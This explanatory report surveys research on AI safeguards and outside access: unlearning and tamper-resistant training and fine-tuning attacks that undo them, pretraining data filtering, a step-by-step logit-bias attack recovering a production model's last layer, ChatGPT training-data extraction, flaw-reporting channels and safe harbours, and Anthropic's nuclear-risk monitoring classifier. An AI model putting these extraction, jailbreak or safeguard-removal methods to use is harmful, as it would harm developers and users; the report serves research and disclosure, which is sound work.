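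*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) later found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model that knew no virology but guessed well could therefore score much higher than 29%, so the scores near 25% suggest that CUT disrupts how a model handles such questions as well as removing facts. When Li and colleagues attacked the unlearned Yi-34B with an automated search for jailbreaks, it still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, while the original model gave the answers in fewer than 50. However, they tried this on only one biology prompt and one security prompt.

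Li and colleagues designed CUT mainly for hosted models. A company can let a customer fine-tune its model, then run the unlearning again before the customer uses it. If the weights are open, an attacker can fine-tune the model after the unlearning, and the company can't run it again. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to make models resist such fine-tuning, including unlearning methods, and concluded that an attacker could consistently undo them within several hundred steps, where a step is one update of the weights. They quote one explanation from earlier work by Jain and colleagues, that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them.

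### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers then tried to train models so that later fine-tuning would fail. A method called TAR simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. Circuit breaking, which resembles CUT, trains a model so that hazardous text produces activations at right angles to the original ones, which scrambles the processing of that text. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and then trains the model against that behaviour.

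These methods seemed to work well in the papers that introduced them, but other teams often got worse results. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defence withstood only several hundred steps when another team attacked it. In the earlier tests that O'Brien and colleagues cite, TAR also made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

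Each team had chosen its own attacks and measure of success, so Hossain and colleagues built a common test. They tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened with TAR, circuit breaking or similar methods. They tried nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. A separate program scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a damaged model may comply with every request and still be useless to a criminal.

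At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models, hardened or not, and every model's worst score was above 0.74. The worst of some 360 attempts is the right measure for open weights because an attacker can make as many attempts as they like in private and needs only one to work.

Hossain and colleagues mainly tested whether a model still refuses, not whether it has dangerous knowledge. Their results therefore provide strong evidence against refusal training as a safeguard for open-weight models, but little about models that never learned the hazardous material. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken as training continues.

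### Deep Ignorance: leaving hazardous text out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using all the data for some models and a filtered version for others. This let them compare each filtered model with an otherwise similar one trained on the unfiltered data.

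Their filter has two stages. The first is a list of technical terms that another model compiled from the 24,453 biology papers accompanying the WMDP benchmark. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, pass without further checks. The second stage is a classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that determines whether each remaining document is really about hazardous biology. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

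The researchers also tried a cruder "strong" filter, which skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the listed terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase, which must have included a lot of harmless biology, but the researchers saw no decline in the models' unrelated abilities. The "weak" version used the strong filter for the main phase and the classifier only in a shorter final phase.

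To test resistance, they fine-tuned the finished models on the same biology papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The filtered models also resisted accidental damage. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology soon undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models' scores.

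The attack costs less than 10,000 steps may suggest. It took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, which would cost less than $150 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be getting good training data, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That is plausible for a lone amateur, but less so for a government or a well-funded group. They also did not measure how data quality affects the attack.

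Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a fact it never learned if someone puts that fact in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the abstract.

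This matters more now that people use models as agents that search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information with a search engine gains little from having a model find it. This seems right for single facts, but a model might still help a novice understand a technical paper or combine several.

The researchers also expected that training a model on false biology would protect it better than filtering alone, so they had another model rewrite the papers with errors. The false papers worked no better than filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess the answers.

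Filtering training data seems to work better for removing dangerous facts than for preventing bad behaviour. Other teams had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing them removes the knowledge, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without learning any particular fact.

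### Evidence since 2025

The main doubt about *Deep Ignorance* is whether it applies to much larger models. Muse Spark Open has more than 100 times as many parameters as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. The limited evidence so far is encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered out individual words and word pieces, because a mostly harmless document may contain a few hazardous lines. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford found filtering had a greater effect on larger models. However, their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

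Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They trained a model on filtered text and, between the normal training steps, trained it to predict the unwanted text less well. They used medical papers as a stand-in for dangerous material. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical text as a model with filtering alone before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. If this holds for larger models and for hazardous biology, an attacker would need far more data, which O'Brien and colleagues identified as the likely bottleneck.

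The evidence is less favourable for models that read DNA or proteins instead of language. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, researchers from Princeton, Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations found that harmful knowledge may persist in such models despite such filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

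However, there is no otherwise identical version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data, so nobody can tell how much harder the filter made this recovery. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compares protein models of several sizes, trained with different amounts of filtering, by measuring how much computing power it takes to restore what the filter removed.

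### Would gated access have been enough?

Most of this work needed white-box access, but not necessarily public weights. For some of the experiments, de facto white-box access on a developer's own servers would have worked just as well.

| Work | Access the researchers needed | Would gated white-box access have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP questions (Li and colleagues) | Ability to send prompts | Yes, and black-box access would do for most uses |
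| CUT unlearning (Li and colleagues) | Activations, and permission to retrain some layers | Yes |
| Common test of tampering (Hossain and colleagues) | Full control of 21 models from several developers | Only if every developer agreed |
| Data filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Control of the training data and of training from scratch | No, because a finished model has already read the data |

Gated access would have worked technically for CUT. The case for open weights is stronger for checking results. Researchers overestimated tamper-resistant training until other teams attacked the hardened models, which they could do without asking permission. If a company had controlled access, it would have decided who could try to disprove its claims. It might have allowed such attempts, but comparing 21 models under the same conditions would have required several companies to agree.

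*Deep Ignorance* required more than access to a finished model, whether gated or open. A laboratory could have invited the researchers to run the experiment there, and several companies already filter their training data. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of these companies had published precise details of what they removed, how they removed it or how they measured success. EleutherAI and its partners released their models and code, so others can build on them. In *Bergson* (2026), for example, researchers fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on biology text and traced its new knowledge back to individual words in that text.

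There are two reasons not to take this as an argument for publishing the weights of every model. Tamper resistance is mainly a problem for open-weight models, so the research partly studied a risk that open release creates. The main experiments also used fairly small models, most with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Researchers needed models they could alter freely, but they didn't need the most capable ones.

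Even the open projects withheld some material. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents their filter removed, and researchers have to apply for the biology papers that accompany WMDP.

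## University researchers who report flaws from outside

Researchers can attack an open-weight model on their own computers without permission, but they can study a closed model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, only with access through its developer. University researchers without a partnership send prompts as any customer would, sometimes with free credits. They have found serious flaws this way and often report them through coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security in which researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing.

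### Recovering a model's last layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that a customer could work out the last layer of some of OpenAI's models from the scores the models gave to possible next words.

A language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its last layer then converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The hidden state is much shorter than the list of scores. In the smallest version of LLaMA, 4,096 numbers become 32,000 scores. The scores therefore can't vary independently, and the way they depend on one another reveals information about the last layer.

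Suppose a model has only three words and a hidden state of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its last layer gives the first word a score of *a*, the second *b* and the third *a* + *b*. One prompt might produce the scores 2, 5 and 7, and another 1, 3 and 4. Someone who sees only the scores will soon notice that the third is always the sum of the other two. They can then infer that the hidden state contains two numbers and work out how the last layer relates the three words. They can't recover the layer exactly, because a model with hidden numbers twice as large and weights half as large would give the same scores.

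The same reasoning works for a real model. If the hidden state has *h* numbers, then after about *h* prompts each new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers, and the count of independent lists stopped rising at 2,048. For the smallest GPT-2 they counted 757 instead of the official 768, and found that the model effectively uses only that many.

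OpenAI's interface did not show customers all the scores. It gave the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the five likeliest tokens. But it also let customers add a "logit bias" to the scores of chosen tokens, to make the model favour or avoid them. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features:

1. They sent a prompt and noted the likeliest token, *R*.
2. They sent it again with a large bias, *B*, on four other tokens, which pushed those tokens into the top five alongside *R*.
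3. They read off the five log-probabilities. Each equals the token's score, including any bias, minus an amount that is the same for every token. Subtracting one log-probability from another removes that amount, so for each boosted token *i*:

   score(*i*) − score(*R*) = logprob(*i*) − logprob(*R*) − *B*

4. They repeated this with four more tokens at a time, and then with other prompts.

They also found a way to get several prompts' worth of scores from one query, which reduced the cost. They tried the attack on five OpenAI models that were available in January 2024:

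| OpenAI model | Numbers in the hidden state | Cost of finding this | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden-state sizes were correct. These results were not enough to build a copy of ChatGPT. In the smallest LLaMA, the last layer contains only about 2% of the weights, and the researchers saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers. A rival might learn more from the size of the hidden state, which tends to increase with the size of the whole model.

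### What OpenAI and Google changed

The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting anything from its models, and deleted the data afterwards. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the hidden-state sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models. They also notified Google and the providers of every other service they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several providers whose services were not. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before the paper came out.

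The paper lists several possible defences. A company could remove the logit bias, or replace it with a list of tokens that the model must not use. It could also add noise to the scores, or refuse requests that both use the bias and ask for log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. OpenAI and Google made changes like these, which made the attack more expensive but still possible. The researchers had already found slower versions that needed no log-probabilities, and they warned that other settings might leak the same information.

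These defences also affect honest users. Developers use the logit bias to control a model's output, and some researchers use it to imitate fine-tuning. Next-word probabilities are among the few kinds of internal information that ordinary customers have been able to get. So when one team reports a leak of this kind, other safety researchers may lose access they were using.

The prices in the table are out of date, since OpenAI has withdrawn ada and babbage and both companies have blocked the cheapest method. Leaks of this kind still matter to developers. OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bug bounty in March that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, including vulnerabilities that expose the company's proprietary information.

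The attack needed only customer access, but the researchers were unusually well connected. Nine of the 14 worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, and the other four were at ETH Zurich, the University of Washington and McGill. They attacked only OpenAI's models because they could not get advance permission for anyone else's. A doctoral student writing to a general support address might not have got permission even from OpenAI. Keeping the weakness secret would not have protected the companies for long, because another team, Finlayson and colleagues, found it at about the same time.

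### ChatGPT's training data

Language models memorise some of their training data and can repeat it word for word, which is a privacy problem if the data includes personal information. Earlier researchers testing GPT-2 for this had to check its output by hand with web searches, and confirmed only about 600 memorised passages. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) automated the check by comparing ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of text from the web. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched.

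ChatGPT at first seemed to have memorised almost none of its training data. The researchers then found prompts that made it drop its usual chatbot style and produce text that looked like web pages. With these prompts, it repeated training data 150 times as often. The researchers spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 passages.

The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and published 90 days later. Delaying publication could not keep the trick secret, because other people had already posted it online in early August without realising that the strange output was training data.

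It was also unclear what OpenAI could fix in 90 days. A company can fairly quickly block the prompts that trigger a leak, but the memorised text stays in the model, and another prompt might extract it. The attack worked on gpt-3.5-turbo but on no other commercial model the researchers tried, so the result doesn't apply to today's ChatGPT. The researchers also found memorised text in open-weight models and told the developers.

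### Where to send a report

The 90-day delay works only if the researcher knows whom to tell. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws to AI companies, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents. They also consulted 49 people at 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. Many of the AI researchers they consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel to use for a particular flaw.

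The systems differ in which reports they accept and how long their forms are. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, has a form with 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form has seven. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Google's programme defines four kinds of prompt attack but covers only three of them.

A flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models too. For example, the same jailbreak may work on several chatbots. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies share flaw reports with competitors, so a researcher who wants every affected company to fix a flaw has to fill in a separate form for each one. In conventional software, coordinating bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass a report on to all the affected companies, but few AI researchers know about these bodies.

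FLARE-AI is a single form meant to replace this duplicated work. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the reporter fills in at least six fields and chooses which companies and agencies should receive the report. FLARE-AI's developers tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

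### Free access for researchers

Companies also offer researchers free access, but not always for safety work:

| Programme | What researchers get | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early access for safety testing | Models before their release | Safety testing |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 of API credits | Mainly safety research |
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | $1,000 of API credits, sometimes more | Safety research |
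| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | A year of free use of OpenAI's products | Science in general |

OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to build new tests for its next models and to demonstrate, under controlled conditions, how those models could cause serious harm. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. OpenAI said the programme did not replace its formal pre-release testing.

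The credit amounts come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology and grades AI companies on safety. Its summer 2025 index included an indicator for how well companies support outside safety researchers. At the prices in the two extraction studies, $1,000 would have paid for the ChatGPT data extraction five times. It would have been just enough to find the hidden-state sizes of both GPT-3.5 models, but not to recover the last layer of either.

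The indicator also covered mentoring and grants. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all provided mentors for MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and OpenAI gave out $10 million in safety grants in 2023. The Institute found no mentoring or funding at Meta, DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. However, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had supported researchers in another way by publishing the weights of their best models, which gives researchers far more freedom than $1,000 of credits does.

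The Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade. It ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a range of external testers.

OpenAI's largest offer to academics supports scientific research in general rather than safety work in particular. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announced in July 2026 that 100,000 researchers would get free access by the end of 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that each will get roughly the equivalent of a $200-a-month subscription for a year. That would cost $2,400, more than twice the usual safety credit. Applicants have to describe their intended scientific use. A computer scientist could use the account to write code for a safety study, but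 the announcement does not mention permission to test the models' safeguards.

Even the safety credits don't automatically come with this permission. According to the Future of Life Institute, the standard usage policies applied to both companies' credit programmes.

### Terms that forbid the research

AI companies' usage policies can be a serious obstacle to this research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the rules of seven AI companies and found that the rules prohibited much of the testing that safety researchers do, such as jailbreaking a model. A company could close the account of a researcher who broke the rules, or sue. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

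Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was investigating whether its model copied existing images. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. In its terms, Midjourney warned anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

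The threat of a lawsuit is less well documented than the suspensions. Longpre and colleagues point out that companies could use two US laws against researchers, one banning unauthorised access to computers and the other banning getting round copyright protection. Their examples of such threats come mainly from computer security. From the AI industry, they cite OpenAI's claim, in its court case with the New York Times, that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

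The effect on research is hard to measure. Longpre and colleagues describe people avoiding sensitive topics, or sharing flaws only with close contacts, for fear of losing their accounts. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who chose to do safety research anyway. It leaves out anyone who gave up, so it could understate the problem. But Longpre and colleagues had personal experience of these obstacles and were arguing for a change, which could have led them to overstate it.

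### The case for a safe harbour

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a safe harbour. The accompanying paper proposes a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It also proposes a technical one, in which the company would promise to try not to suspend those people's accounts and to offer an appeal if it did. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, protect other users' privacy, and keep details of the flaws confidential for an agreed period.

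Companies have good reasons to be cautious. A researcher checking whether a chatbot will help build a weapon may type exactly what a criminal would, and the company sees only the prompts. If anyone could avoid a ban by claiming to be a researcher, criminals would make that claim too. Companies also have less admirable reasons, since independent tests can lead to bad publicity and lawsuits.

The legal promise is easier to defend against the first objection. A lawsuit comes after the event, when there is evidence of whether the person reported the flaw or exploited it. Longpre and colleagues want protection to depend on this conduct, and they don't want the company to be the only judge of good faith. Criminals would gain little from a promise with these conditions.

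Suspensions are harder because a company may need to stop a dangerous user immediately. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data. Outside vetting would stop companies from picking only friendly researchers, but it might exclude people like Southen, who had no university to vouch for him. An independent appeals process would help them more, but only after the company had interrupted their work.

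A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal law. Testing whether an image generator will produce child abuse images may be illegal whatever the tester's purpose, so only governments can provide a safe harbour for that work.

### What has changed by 2026

OpenAI acted first, extending its existing safe harbour for security researchers to some academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports two other improvements. Anthropic began paying for new jailbreaks that work across many dangerous topics, and Cohere allowed stress tests of its models, though without an explicit legal promise. Meta's protection covered only security research, and Meta kept the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Klyman and colleagues concluded that no major developer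 offered comprehensive protection.

OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty goes further in some respects. It covers attacks in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack a user's AI agent, for example to steal private data, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks, but OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological misuse, which researchers must apply to join. A researcher who finds a biological jailbreak outside one of these campaigns may get no reward. The bounty's scope also doesn't determine whether searching for a flaw breaks the terms of service.

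HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other businesses, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour builds on a 2022 US Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the computer access law. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of a company that has adopted it. Anthropic receives flaw reports through HackerOne, but using the platform does not by itself commit a company to the new terms.

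Legislators could make protection compulsory. The Federation of American Scientists proposed in 2024 that Congress create a safe harbour for research on generative AI. Klyman and colleagues also want legislation if companies don't act voluntarily, and point out that the European Union already protects independent research on social media platforms.

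## The nuclear-risk classifier: Anthropic and the US national laboratories

Nuclear weapons experts in the US government know which chatbot answers would help someone build a bomb, but much of that knowledge is secret. It is held by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and by the department's national laboratories. The researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data could tell OpenAI everything they knew about the flaw and later tell the public, but the nuclear experts can't share what they know so freely.

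Anthropic could test its Claude models however it liked, but its staff couldn't be sure which answers were dangerous. Unlike the GPT-2 and LLaMA cases, where researchers wanted a company's model, here the company wanted knowledge from the researchers, who could share only part of it.

### Why nuclear knowledge is a special case

Government information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 instead makes certain information about nuclear weapons, called "restricted data", secret from the moment it exists. This applies even if a student works it out alone from library books.

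In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Three years later, the writer Howard Morland used interviews and public material to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that combining the facts was dangerous even though each one was public, and a court temporarily stopped The Progressive magazine from publishing his article.

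Because a language model also combines public facts, Zhang and Henderson think a court could well treat a bomb design written by a chatbot as restricted data, although the Progressive ruling does not bind other courts. This complicates ordinary red-teaming. If Anthropic's staff got a working design out of Claude, they might not recognise it, and they might not be allowed to pass it on if they did.

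The NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024. That October, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI systems in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

### From secret knowledge to a filter

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the NNSA and the national laboratories to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear subjects. They built it in several steps:

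1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
2. The agency used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic to see it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that works somewhat like an email spam filter.
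4. Starting from example prompts supplied by the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and the two repeated the cycle.
6. Anthropic began running the classifier on a percentage of real conversations with Claude.

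The artificial prompts solved a problem for each side. Anthropic did not want to show its users' conversations to a national security agency, and the agency could not show Anthropic classified material. According to Anthropic, working around these limits was harder than the technical work.

Anthropic says little about how it trained the classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company used the artificial prompts for both training and testing. It is unclear whether the final test used new prompts. If Anthropic corrected the classifier's mistakes on some prompts and then scored it on the same prompts, the published scores would be too high.

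The indicators may also have gaps, because the NNSA had to leave out anything too secret to share. The classifier could therefore miss a conversation that looks innocent to anyone who doesn't know a particular classified fact. Anthropic can't find such a gap without the agency's help.

### The test results

| Measure | Published result |
|---|---|
| Worrying prompts that the classifier caught | 94.8% |
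| Harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged | None |
| All prompts that it labelled correctly | 96.2% |

The test set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic did not say how many were harmless, but the percentages allow an estimate. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of worrying prompts that it missed, and these made up 3.8% of the whole set, so worrying prompts must have been about 73% of the total (3.8 ÷ 5.2). A set of 300 would then have about 220 worrying prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

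A perfect score on a small number of harmless prompts doesn't rule out false alarms. Suppose, as an illustration, that all 300 prompts had been harmless and that the classifier really flags 1% of such prompts. It would still have a 5% chance of getting through the test without a mistake:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At the usual 95% confidence level, a classifier that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 1%. With 80 harmless prompts, the rate could be almost 4%. Anthropic wrote that its result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the test is too small to support that.

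### Rare misuse and false alarms

If one text in 100 on a website had been machine-written, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector would have flagged mostly human-written texts. People who want help with a nuclear weapon are presumably much rarer than one in 100.

As a second illustration, suppose that 100 out of 10 million conversations are worrying. A classifier that catches 95% of them flags 95. If it also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 95 of some 10,100 flags are then correct, or fewer than one in 100. The result depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

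| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

At least half of the classifier's flags would be correct only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 100,000 harmless conversations. To show that its error rate is that low, Anthropic would need to run it on roughly 300,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

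These figures are probably too pessimistic for a nuclear classifier, because most people talk to chatbots about other things, such as recipes or spreadsheets, which it should almost never flag. If only 50,000 of the 10 million conversations touch on nuclear subjects and all the false alarms come from these, a rate of 0.1% would produce about 50 false alarms, and roughly two-thirds of the flags would be correct. At 1% there would be about 500, and only 16% of the flags would be correct. The share of correct flags therefore depends heavily on how the classifier handles reactor engineers, medical physicists and people reading the news, and about 80 artificial prompts aren't enough to measure that.

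During a period of tension in the Middle East, Anthropic's classifier mistakenly flagged some conversations that were only about current events. News of this kind also increases the number of harmless conversations about nuclear weapons, so false alarms can rise sharply even if the classifier hasn't changed. Anthropic caught the mistakes with a second check called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that these conversations were harmless.

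A second check can make a fairly inaccurate filter useful. If it dismissed 99% of the 10,000 false alarms in the illustration and kept all 95 correct flags, about half of the remaining flags would be correct. Anthropic has not published the accuracy of its second check. It describes the classifier as a monitoring tool, so a user who triggers a false alarm may lose only some privacy. False alarms would do more harm if the classifier blocked answers, since a student could lose help with nuclear engineering coursework.

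Anthropic says the classifier has worked well on real conversations, but the one correct detection it describes involved its own red-teamers. They were typing deliberately worrying prompts as part of their routine work and did not know the classifier was running. That it caught them is reassuring, though a spy posing as a reactor engineer would probably be harder to spot. Nobody knows how many real attempts at misuse the classifier has missed, because a missed attempt looks like any other conversation.

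### What outsiders cannot check

The main objection to this safeguard is that outsiders can't verify that it addresses a real danger or that it works. Anthropic's account omits the indicators, the test prompts, and what the NNSA got Claude to produce in a year of red-teaming, so readers can't tell whether Claude ever gave useful help with a weapon. The NNSA confirmed the test labels, but it had helped build the classifier, so its check was not independent. Tamper-resistant training for open-weight models also looked effective until other teams attacked it, and no outside team can attack this classifier under the conditions its makers had.

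An obvious objection to publishing the indicators is that an attacker could use the list to rephrase questions and avoid detection. The list might also hint at which parts of a weapon design matter most. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, a page from the AI companies' industry body, says that nuclear publications may create significant hazards and that the Forum will release them only after domain experts have reviewed them. Secrecy also prevents attackers from practising. Anyone could keep revising text until it passed OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, but a Claude user whose conversation is only monitored doesn't find out whether the classifier flagged it.

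This is a good reason to keep the indicators and the worrying prompts secret, but not to withhold everything else. Anthropic could say how many prompts of each kind it used and how many flags on real conversations turned out to be wrong. It could probably publish most of the harmless prompts too, since questions about coursework or medical isotopes reveal little. Government scientists who had no role in building the classifier could write their own secret test and publish only the score. A public test built, like WMDP, from questions that leave out the most sensitive knowledge would be another partial solution.

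Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people can use AI models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate less on restricting information and more on what happens after people obtain it. Phillips similarly thought his student design showed the need for stronger safeguards on plutonium. Like DNA screening, controls on material work whichever AI model someone uses. But the classifier could still help by alerting a company to someone's intentions before that person tries to get any material.

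### Since the announcement

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. No other AI developer appears to have announced implementing it, and the Forum's page on its nuclear work lists none. Some may use similar filters without announcing them.

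Developers copying the method would also need both Anthropic's code and the NNSA's time. Anthropic presented the method as a blueprint for developers working in partnership with the agency, which assumes that the agency has time for each developer. Zhang and Henderson doubt that private conversations with the government can work for more than a handful of large companies, and they want a clear process that smaller developers can use.

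The original partnership then ran into a political dispute. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (AP, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The department does not seem to have announced the result.

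The order did not prevent Anthropic from running a classifier on its own servers. But if the NNSA stopped cooperating, Anthropic would have only the indicators it already had, and no one with the right knowledge would check them against newer, more capable models. The company couldn't easily replace the agency with a university, as it might if the safeguard were based on published science.

Some cooperation continued, though on cybersecurity. AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested sensitive government computer systems together.

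Anthropic's 2026 system cards differ in how they cover nuclear risks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, has a section on radiological and nuclear risks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no nuclear section and sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological risks. The omission doesn't show that Anthropic stopped testing for nuclear risks or switched off the classifier. That month the company was advertising for analysts to work on nuclear as well as chemical and biological harm, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*.

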